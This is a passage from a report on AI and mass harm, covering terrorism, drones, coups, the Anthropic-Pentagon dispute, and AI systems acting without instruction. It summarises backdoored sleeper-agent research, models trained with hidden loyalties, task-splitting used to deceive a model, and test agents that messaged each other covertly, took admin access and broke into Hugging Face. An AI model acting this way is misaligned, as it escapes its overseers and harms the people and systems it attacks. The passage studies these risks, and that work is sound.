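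Boko Haram is also an unusual case for judging how much AI helps weak attackers. It has many fighters, captured weapons and years of combat experience, so it can try a chatbot's suggestions and discard the bad ones, whereas a lone attacker usually gets one attempt.

Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews matched his own findings. He calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves what groups can already do and is less likely to produce new types of attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly describes the likely effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

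Extremists' past habits support this view. In an article for the Hudson Institute, Broekaret and Clarke describe the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists mostly adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used smart glasses for reconnaissance, then killed 14 people by driving a pickup truck into a crowd. But chatbots are also cheap and simple, and if capable AI agents become just as easy to use, the same habits would lead extremists to adopt them.

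### Can a chatbot make someone violent?

AI could also lead to more attempted attacks by strengthening people's desire to carry them out. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation, has warned that chatbots might radicalise their users. An article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questions the strength of the evidence for that warning.

The best-known case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion, which responded warmly when he told it he was an assassin. But he had started using the app only that month, and prosecutors said that earlier in the year he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. The companion therefore probably did not give him the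 idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

Some chatbots have encouraged violence in tests. In the study where researchers posed as 13-year-olds, a chatbot on Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, suggested using a gun on the chief executive of a health insurance company. Claude tended to discourage the supposed attackers. Because no real teenagers were involved, the study can't show whether the chatbots' replies would have made one more dangerous or calmer.

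Conversations that develop over weeks may matter more than a single shocking reply. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a report by the extremism research organisation ISD, recommends that companies test how chatbots behave in longer, escalating conversations and do more than refuse requests and close accounts. The Tumbler Ridge killer, for example, moved to a second account after OpenAI banned her. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, describes a new Christchurch Call Foundation test of how 11 chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance, and says that almost nobody else is measuring this risk.

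Chatbots can also weaken extreme beliefs. In experiments published in 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, a company that wants to keep people using its companion app has a reason to make the app agree with them. Nobody knows which effect is larger among people close to violence. The companies hold conversations that might show this, but so few users ever attack anyone that even those records might not give a clear answer.

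### Drones and the people who fly them

AI can advise an attacker through a chatbot, and it can also take a person's place in an attack by operating a drone. Armed groups adopted small drones well before AI could fly them. Islamic State was using modified drones against Iraqi and American forces in 2017, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

Mexican drug cartels have since used drones on a larger scale. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Better recording may explain some of the increase, but probably not a 47-fold rise in two years. AI does not explain the rise. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the spread so far to human skill, and they argue that people learn things in war zones that AI can't teach them, such as how to use a drone under fire and evade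 countermeasures. Ukrainian investigators have looked into reports that people linked to the cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, though the number of attacks was already rising before then.

A large attack with small drones can take a lot of organisation, as the most ambitious one so far shows. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones at air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, and that about ten of those were beyond repair. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and that every drone had its own operator. The lorry drivers who transported the drones apparently did not know what they were carrying.

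If software had replaced all 117 operators, the attack would have needed far fewer people. Somebody would still have had to obtain the drones and explosives, smuggle them into a country at war and keep the plan secret for a year and a half. A private group would have had to do this without a government's money and while the police in its own country were looking for it.

#### How far autonomous targeting has come

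In the war in Ukraine, a person usually chooses the target, and software may steer the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit used three people to run a group of linked drones that would otherwise have needed nine. People still decided what to attack in both cases.

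Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, calls autonomous force "still a work in progress". He wrote most of the article in late 2024, so the software has had time to improve. He co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers, a commercial interest he discloses.

Fishman argues that terrorists could use autonomous weapons that an army would reject. Armies worry about hitting the wrong target, wasting an expensive weapon and the political consequences of a mistake, but these matter much less to someone who wants to kill strangers in a street. The victims would not be hiding or jamming signals, as soldiers do, and a crude open-weight model running on the drone might be accurate enough. No armed group seems to have carried out a confirmed attack with a drone that selects its own human victims, but Fishman expects attacks with autonomous or partly autonomous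 weapons within the next few years.

### Three attackers and ten million drones

Russell imagined three people killing a million New Yorkers with tiny armed drones, with one in ten reaching a victim. The table shows how many drones would be needed for various death tolls if each successful drone killed one person.

| Deaths | Drones needed if one in ten succeeds | Drones needed if one in two succeeds |
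|---|---|---|
| 192 (Daegu subway fire) | 1,920 | 384 |
| 2,977 (11 September attacks) | 29,770 | 5,954 |
| 1 million (Russell's example) | 10 million | 2 million |

Russell is right that controlling many drones no longer takes many people. In September 2024 a Chinese company flew more than 10,000 light-show drones over Shenzhen from one computer. Those drones followed fixed routes and carried only lights, but they show that a shortage of pilots would not prevent a huge attack.

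Supply is a much bigger obstacle. Ukraine's entire drone industry, with a government buying its products in wartime, made roughly 2 million small attack drones in 2024, so the ten million in Russell's attack would take about five years of that output. The attackers would also need ten tonnes of explosive for every gram each drone carried. If the three attackers each got one drone ready every minute for ten hours a day, preparing them all would take about 15 years. They could avoid this work only by buying finished weapons in bulk from a seller who didn't ask what they were for.

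An attack just large enough to kill more people than those of 11 September would be more feasible. At the same pace, three people could prepare 30,000 drones in about 17 days, but they would still have to buy the drones and fill them with explosives without being noticed.

The assumption of one death per successful drone suits the tiny weapons Russell had in mind, but a bigger drone can carry more explosive and kill many people in a crowd. In October 2023, drones carrying explosives struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killing at least 89 people by the government's count. Nobody claimed responsibility, and it isn't known who launched the drones or how many people that took. The toll was close to that of the lorry attack in Nice, so drones can already kill as many people as some of the deadliest attacks by one person, without the thousands of machines in the table.

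Jamming can cut a pilot's link to a drone, but it works less well against a drone that steers itself. Nets, barriers and walls work against both kinds, and Fishman recommends that likely targets install some of them. Countermeasures would help most against the largest attacks, because releasing millions of drones would take time, during which people could get indoors and soldiers could find the launch sites. A few drones aimed at an outdoor crowd could finish their attack before anyone reacted.

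### Killing chosen people

Fishman thinks selective killing is the nearer danger. He expects AI to help small groups mainly by letting them kill particular people accurately from a distance, which does not require a weapon of mass destruction. His forecast is easier to believe for the next few years because the obstacles to Russell's attack mostly disappear when the attacker needs only one drone to kill one chosen person.

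Attackers have already used human-controlled drones against national leaders. Drones exploded near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech in Caracas in 2018, and others struck the home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, in 2021. Both men survived. Better guidance might have changed the outcome, and it would also let people who can't fly a drone well carry out such attacks.

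Being able to attack from a distance may also increase the number of attempts. An assassin with a pistol has to get close and will probably be killed or caught, which deters people who are unwilling to take that risk. If he could send a drone from another district and leave before it arrived, he would face much less risk. Police could still trace him through purchases, recordings and debris, but the threat of prison deters fewer people when they think they can get away.

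Selective killing barely changes the capacity for mass harm as long as each attack kills one or two people. A group that repeated such attacks could kill many more, particularly if it picked victims by their religion or ethnicity. Even one assassination can have effects far greater than its death toll suggests. Gavrilo Princip shot two people in Sarajevo in June 1914, and the war that followed killed millions, though governments had to choose to start it and armies had to be willing to fight.

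## How dangerous governments and organisations are restrained, and what happens when AI replaces people

States have caused the largest death tolls, and their rulers depend on other people's obedience. Most restraints on rulers therefore work by giving others a chance to refuse, obstruct or retaliate.

### How a leader gets other people to kill

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Psychologists group these traits with Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people, and call the four the "dark tetrad". According to *Risks from malevolent actors*, a problem profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Althaus and Baumann want better ways to measure these traits. A useful test would have to be hard to cheat,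 because anyone seeking power has a reason to give answers that make them look good.

Such people may be more common among leaders than in the population, because they tend to want power more. Suppose 1 per cent of people have these traits strongly, and each of them is five times as likely as anyone else to become a head of government. About 5 per cent of the world's heads of government, or roughly nine people, would then have the traits.

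The historical evidence for the theory is weaker than it looks. Studying only the leaders who were in charge during catastrophes doesn't show how many equally cruel leaders never killed on that scale. Dead dictators also can't be given personality tests, and a leader's personality doesn't explain why other people went along with him.

In Rwanda, a group of extremist officers and politicians took over the state after the president's plane was shot down on 6 April 1994. They used the existing chain of prefects, mayors and local councillors to call men out to kill. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part, or 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. He also interviewed 210 convicted killers, who mostly described fear of an advancing rebel army and pressure from other Hutus. They mentioned long-standing hatred of Tutsis less often. Convicts have a reason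 to say that others pressured them, but their answers fit how the killing spread.

The prefect of Butare, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, opposed the killing and largely held it off for almost two weeks, protecting a great many people until the government dismissed him. The interim president came to Butare and gave a speech urging people to do their "work". Large massacres began within days, and Habyalimana was among those killed.

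### Courts and parliaments

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 members had entered the building, some by climbing fences, and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It attributed the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

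In March 1933, Germany's parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote. A parliament can only withdraw a ruler's legal authority if its members are free to vote, and the vote only matters if the people with guns respect it.

### Soldiers who refuse

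Bangladesh's generals brought down Sheikh Hasina by deciding together that their troops would not fire on civilians. In China, a single general's refusal did not stop the army. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army corps against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities court-martialled him, other officers took his men into Beijing, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

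Few people refuse harmful orders, even when they would suffer little for refusing. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered a German police battalion to kill Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, but offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward. More dropped out after the shooting started, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

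An invented example shows why the number of refusals matters. Suppose a ruler has 100 army units and can carry out a massacre as long as no more than 20 of them refuse. If each unit has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, he will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. If the chance is 30 per cent, he will succeed about 2 per cent of the time. In reality commanders watch each other, so refusals come in waves. An army chief who refuses openly can start a wave, but if a corps commander refuses alone, the ruler may replace him with somebody more obedient.

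### Rivals and the economy

Dictators often have more to fear from rivals than from the public. The Rwandan genocide ended in July 1994 because a mainly Tutsi rebel army defeated the government. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías Nguema killed or drove out perhaps a third of the population before his nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in 1979. Obiang ended the worst of the terror but then ruled as a dictator for decades. Coups also fail, as in July 1944, when German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb but only injured him. The war in Europe went on for more than nine months.

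Many dictators fear their generals so much that they build a second armed force to protect themselves from the first. Saddam Hussein had a Republican Guard and, for further protection, a Special Republican Guard. Dividing the armed forces makes them worse at fighting, and the dictator still has to trust whoever commands the guards.

Rulers also need people to work. South Africa's apartheid government depended on black workers to run the country's mines and factories, and their strikes in the 1980s helped push it to negotiate. But this dependence doesn't protect people whom a ruler considers expendable. Stalin's government exported more than a million tonnes of grain in 1933, while millions of its people were starving. Rulers whose income comes from oil need their people less, since a small workforce, often partly foreign, can produce most of the state's income.

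### Pressure from other countries

Fear of retaliation probably helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons against each other, though luck also played a part. It did not prevent Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973, when most observers believed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Deterrence also does little to protect a ruler's own subjects, because other governments rarely threaten war over a massacre inside another country.

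Arms control can remove weapons that governments are willing to give up. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in 2023. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. In 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

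Sanctions have a similarly mixed record. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 after years of sanctions, though the American invasion of Iraq that spring may also have influenced the decision. The United Nations tightened sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, but the country has carried out five more tests since then, and its leaders were willing to let their people suffer the hardship.

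### Who can order a nuclear launch

In the United States, the president can legally order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The two-person rule stops a rogue member of a missile crew from launching alone, but it doesn't stop a rogue president, because the crew checks only that an order is genuine, without judging whether it is sane.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from training and later discharged him. James Schlesinger, Nixon's last defence secretary, later said that in the final days of the presidency he had told commanders to check any unusual order with him first. He had no clear legal power to require this, and no such order came, so nobody knows whether the commanders would have obeyed him.

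Human judgement has worked better lower in the chain of command. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. An automatic link would have passed the warning on. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement has no legal force.

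### Companies

Companies can also kill large numbers of people, usually unintentionally. Regulators can keep a dangerous product off the market. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. If regulation fails, victims can sue, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the company settled for $470 million.

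The limit on what a company can pay weakens the threat of a lawsuit most when the possible harm is largest. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most its entire worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million.

### Coups with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They reason that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help, that someone could build it to be loyal to one person, and that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

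#### AI that replaces soldiers and officials

Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep communications working. If AI did all this work, a leader would not need their consent.

He would not have to replace all of them, either. Suppose the ruler with 100 army units replaces some of them with machines that always obey. Each remaining human unit has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, and he still succeeds if no more than 20 units refuse.

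| Machine units | Human units | Chance that no more than 20 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2% |
| 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 76% |
| 60 | 40 | More than 99% |

If the ruler replaced two fifths of the army with machines, he would probably succeed instead of almost certainly failing. A real coup might need fewer machines, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

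Physical limits make soldiers hard to replace. Drones can kill people, but holding a city means searching houses, guarding prisoners and manning checkpoints for months. People also build, load and repair the drones, and any of them could refuse or sabotage the work. The AI runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling, and chips that only a few factories can make.

Office work has no such limits. AI could read intercepted messages and compile arrest lists long before a robot could make an arrest. A ruler might therefore stop needing many of his officials years before he could do without soldiers.

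#### AI that obeys one person

A soldier may refuse an order because of his conscience, his oath or his fear of a later trial. Whether an AI system refuses depends mostly on how its developers trained it. A head of state could openly order systems that put his commands above the law. The head of an AI company could do something similar in secret by training a model that passes every safety test and then helps with a coup once the army has adopted it. If that model helped train newer models, it might pass on the hidden loyalty.

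Experiments have shown that a simple version of this is possible. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, four teams looked for an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. An inspector with full access might therefore catch a hidden loyalty, but an ordinary customer probably would not. A conspirator would also presumably hide it more carefully than the researchers did.

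Developers can also train models to refuse. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The document compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training worked, every copy of the model might refuse at once, which almost never happens with human soldiers.

But the copies could also all fail at once, if someone retrained the model or found wording that deceived it. An official could prepare a purge by splitting it into small, innocent-looking tasks, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with their attacks. A ruler who relied on AI would also run a risk, because he would have to trust machines he probably did not understand.

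The law could require military AI to refuse criminal orders. Soldiers in many countries already have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI. Such rules would work best if governments adopted them early, while enough people could still enforce them, because a leader who already had an army of obedient machines could ignore them.

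#### AI that only a few people can use

Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few officials or company executives could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and then use them to build up power until nobody could stop them.

Several companies in the United States and China now have models of roughly similar ability, so anyone who misused one would face opponents with another. This protection would weaken if one project pulled far ahead, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its research, or if a company kept its best model for internal use. Safety measures can also weaken it. OpenAI's limits on who can use GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities keep them from criminals but leave fewer people able to use them or defend against them.

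Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their most capable systems with several independent bodies, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could then corrupt only part of an army. But each extra body with access to a model is another place criminals could steal it from.

#### A sceptical estimate

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers it implausible that AI would bring about a totalitarian regime controlling most or all of humanity. Totalitarian states are rare, and he thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. War seems to him the biggest threat, because new technologies have often caused mass destruction through war, and because he sees specific ways AI could make war more likely or more deadly.

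He acknowledges that his ratings are a first impression. He based his scenarios partly on a 2019 survey of experts, whose median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. His ratings are for a worldwide regime. A coup in one country is smaller and more likely, and could still lead to millions of deaths.

### Surveillance and repression so far

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. The regime still fell that autumn. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the armed men waiting for them did not shoot. The Stasi had identified many of the regime's opponents, but that information was no use without people willing to act against a crowd.

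AI can already do some of the work of surveillance. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases were followed by less unrest than would otherwise have been expected. This suggests that AI surveillance helps prevent protests, though police still have to make the arrests.

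Governments may also want to use chatbots for this work. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. OpenAI published no evidence that anyone had built the system.

Suppliers sometimes refuse to serve a government. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper's sources said that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

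### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's refusal led to a much bigger conflict in the United States. The Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

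*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which it obtained AI services.

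#### What each side wanted

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave the company's reasons. American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A clause allowing any lawful use would allow this unless Congress changed the law.

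Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that today's AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He did not oppose such weapons in principle. He said they might prove critical for national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. He also argued that, without proper oversight, they could not exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. This argument would apply even to weapons that never missed, because a soldier's judgement includes deciding that an order is wrong.

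The department's case also deserves weight. A company that can veto lawful military operations has a power nobody elected it to hold, and voters can't remove its head as they can a president. When Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February, he called their concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a military supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

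Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that most customers were unaffected.

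#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before declaring Anthropic a danger to national security.

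In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority thought the company's actions mattered, rather than its motives. They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the contract allowed.

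The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The appeals court accepted that the law in the San Francisco case required a bad motive, but found no such requirement in the law it was considering. The dissenting judge thought both laws required a bad motive.

The two courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two bans were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the department used its model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, but the appeals court considered it enough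 that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates.

They also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. One involved the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the issue.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

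#### What the dispute means for refusal

The disagreement was about what the contract would permit, and does not show that the department planned any misuse. The case still shows how little a supplier can do to prevent it. A contractual ban stops a government only if the government keeps its word or a court enforces the contract, and a company that can't see how its model is used would not know when to sue.

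A refusal trained into the model would work without anyone's permission, but it is what worried the appeals court. If the ruling stands, a company that trains a model to refuse certain military orders gives the department a legal reason to exclude that company, and other companies may then be reluctant to train their models this way. The department also has a real problem, because a model that refuses an unlawful order may mistakenly refuse a lawful one in the middle of a battle.

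Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses. Davidson and colleagues may be right to recommend multiple suppliers as a protection against hidden loyalties, but Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had others to choose from. Suppliers' refusals would restrain a government much more if all suppliers kept the same limits, or if the law imposed those limits on the government itself.

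### Kemp's "agents of doom"

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies the collapse of societies, thinks catastrophic risks come from powerful institutions, which he calls "agents of doom", rather than from lone fanatics. CSER, the university's research centre on existential risk, quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". In an interview published in the Burlington Gazette, *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry rather than humanity as a whole or human nature.

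The record of killing by states supports him. His view also explains how an institution can create a huge risk without a sadist in charge, which a theory about malevolent leaders misses. This can happen if secrecy keeps outsiders from objecting and competition puts any member who slows down at a disadvantage.

Climate change is a less clear case. The Carbon Majors database traces about 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 fossil fuel producers, but most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel. The producers bear a lot of responsibility for lobbying and misleading people, but billions of people also wanted cheap energy.

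Kemp's view also doesn't rule out danger from individuals, because the people who use a dangerous technology need not be the ones who created it. If the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from Fort Detrick, a government institution produced it and one person mailed it. Torres had earlier concentrated on which individuals would destroy the world. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres accepts Kemp's question about who would be most responsible and argues for combining the two approaches.

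How easily a technology spreads partly determines which view deserves more attention. Nuclear weapons have stayed with states, so the task is mostly to restrain those states. AI models may spread much further, because developers publish them or somebody steals them. Even then, a few large companies would have decided to build them, and regulators can find a company far more easily than they can find an unknown future attacker.

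## AI systems that cause harm on their own

So far this report has considered dangerous people, acting alone or in organisations. But in July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though no person had told them to.

### Misuse and unintended harm

An AI system can do harm that no user intended, for example by breaking rules to finish its task or by pursuing an aim its developers never meant to give it. This differs from misuse, in which somebody uses an AI system to do harm they intend, as the hackers did when they directed agents against online shops.

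Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that a system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile. More computing power, wider access and more time to run would help with many tasks, so a system may seek them even if nobody gave it that goal. Whether it does depends on the system and its constraints, and philosophers disagree about how general this tendency is.

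AI systems could also cause a catastrophe without intending to kill anyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imaginary events that kill nearly everyone by whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. In its example where nobody intended to kill, which is a story and not a forecast, robots take over the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve.

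Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. One risk, listed separately from people using AI as a weapon, was that AI would have dangerous abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment (a mismatch between a system's goals and people's) or accident. On average, the experts gave this risk a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if developers and governments took no extra precautions. They gave competition between AI developers or states a lower chance, 16.6 per cent, though the two risks tied for the highest average severity rating. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so neither percentage is an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

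Whether a user intended the harm affects which safeguards can work. A developer can refuse a malicious user's requests, ban the account or call the police. If no user intended the harm, the developer has to restrain the system itself.

### The comparison with companies

Societies already restrain murderers, ruthless companies and aggressive states with police, courts, competitors and armies, and most people live safely most of the time. Perhaps societies could restrain dangerous AI systems in much the same way.

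*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the strongest form of this argument by applying the usual case for AI catastrophe to companies. That case is roughly that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, that nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and that systems more capable than any person will therefore take control and use it badly. Large companies also pursue goals, which differ from what most people want. Nobody knows how to give companies exactly the right goals either, and they can do far more than any individual. Companies cause serious problems, but they have not taken over the world or destroyed it. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI therefore has to explain why it doesn't apply to companies.

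Grace adds that particularly evil people mostly behave themselves because serious crime is not in their interests. AI systems might also start with fewer resources than people. They would probably have no property, votes or wages, since their owners would keep the money. Intelligence alone also brings little power. The Manhattan Project had the help of John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician, but it still needed a huge workforce and several years. We should not expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than one person to match what a whole society can do.

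Grace herself mentions the most obvious difference, which is that companies are made of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, as soldiers and officials can under a dictator. A company staffed by AI agents might have nobody inside who would object.

The Manhattan Project example also assumes a single AI system, but a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Grace accepts that a society-sized group of AI systems might achieve what a society can. States are also a less comforting comparison than companies, because they are more powerful and, although humanity has survived them, they have killed many millions of people.

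*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that earlier work already answers Grace's objections to the case for AI catastrophe, or that a slightly different version of the case avoids them. Grace does not claim to have refuted the case, and she considers catastrophe a reasonable concern, but she sees no way to conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

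### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The fullest account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, sent two employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

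OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block Sol from hacking so that it could measure that ability. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way.

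OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The table combines dates that METR established with some that OpenAI supplied.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training use improvised message boards |
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to the software store |
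| 4–6 July | Agents overload the store; OpenAI investigates and replaces it, erasing the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same time |
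| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 13–19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems |

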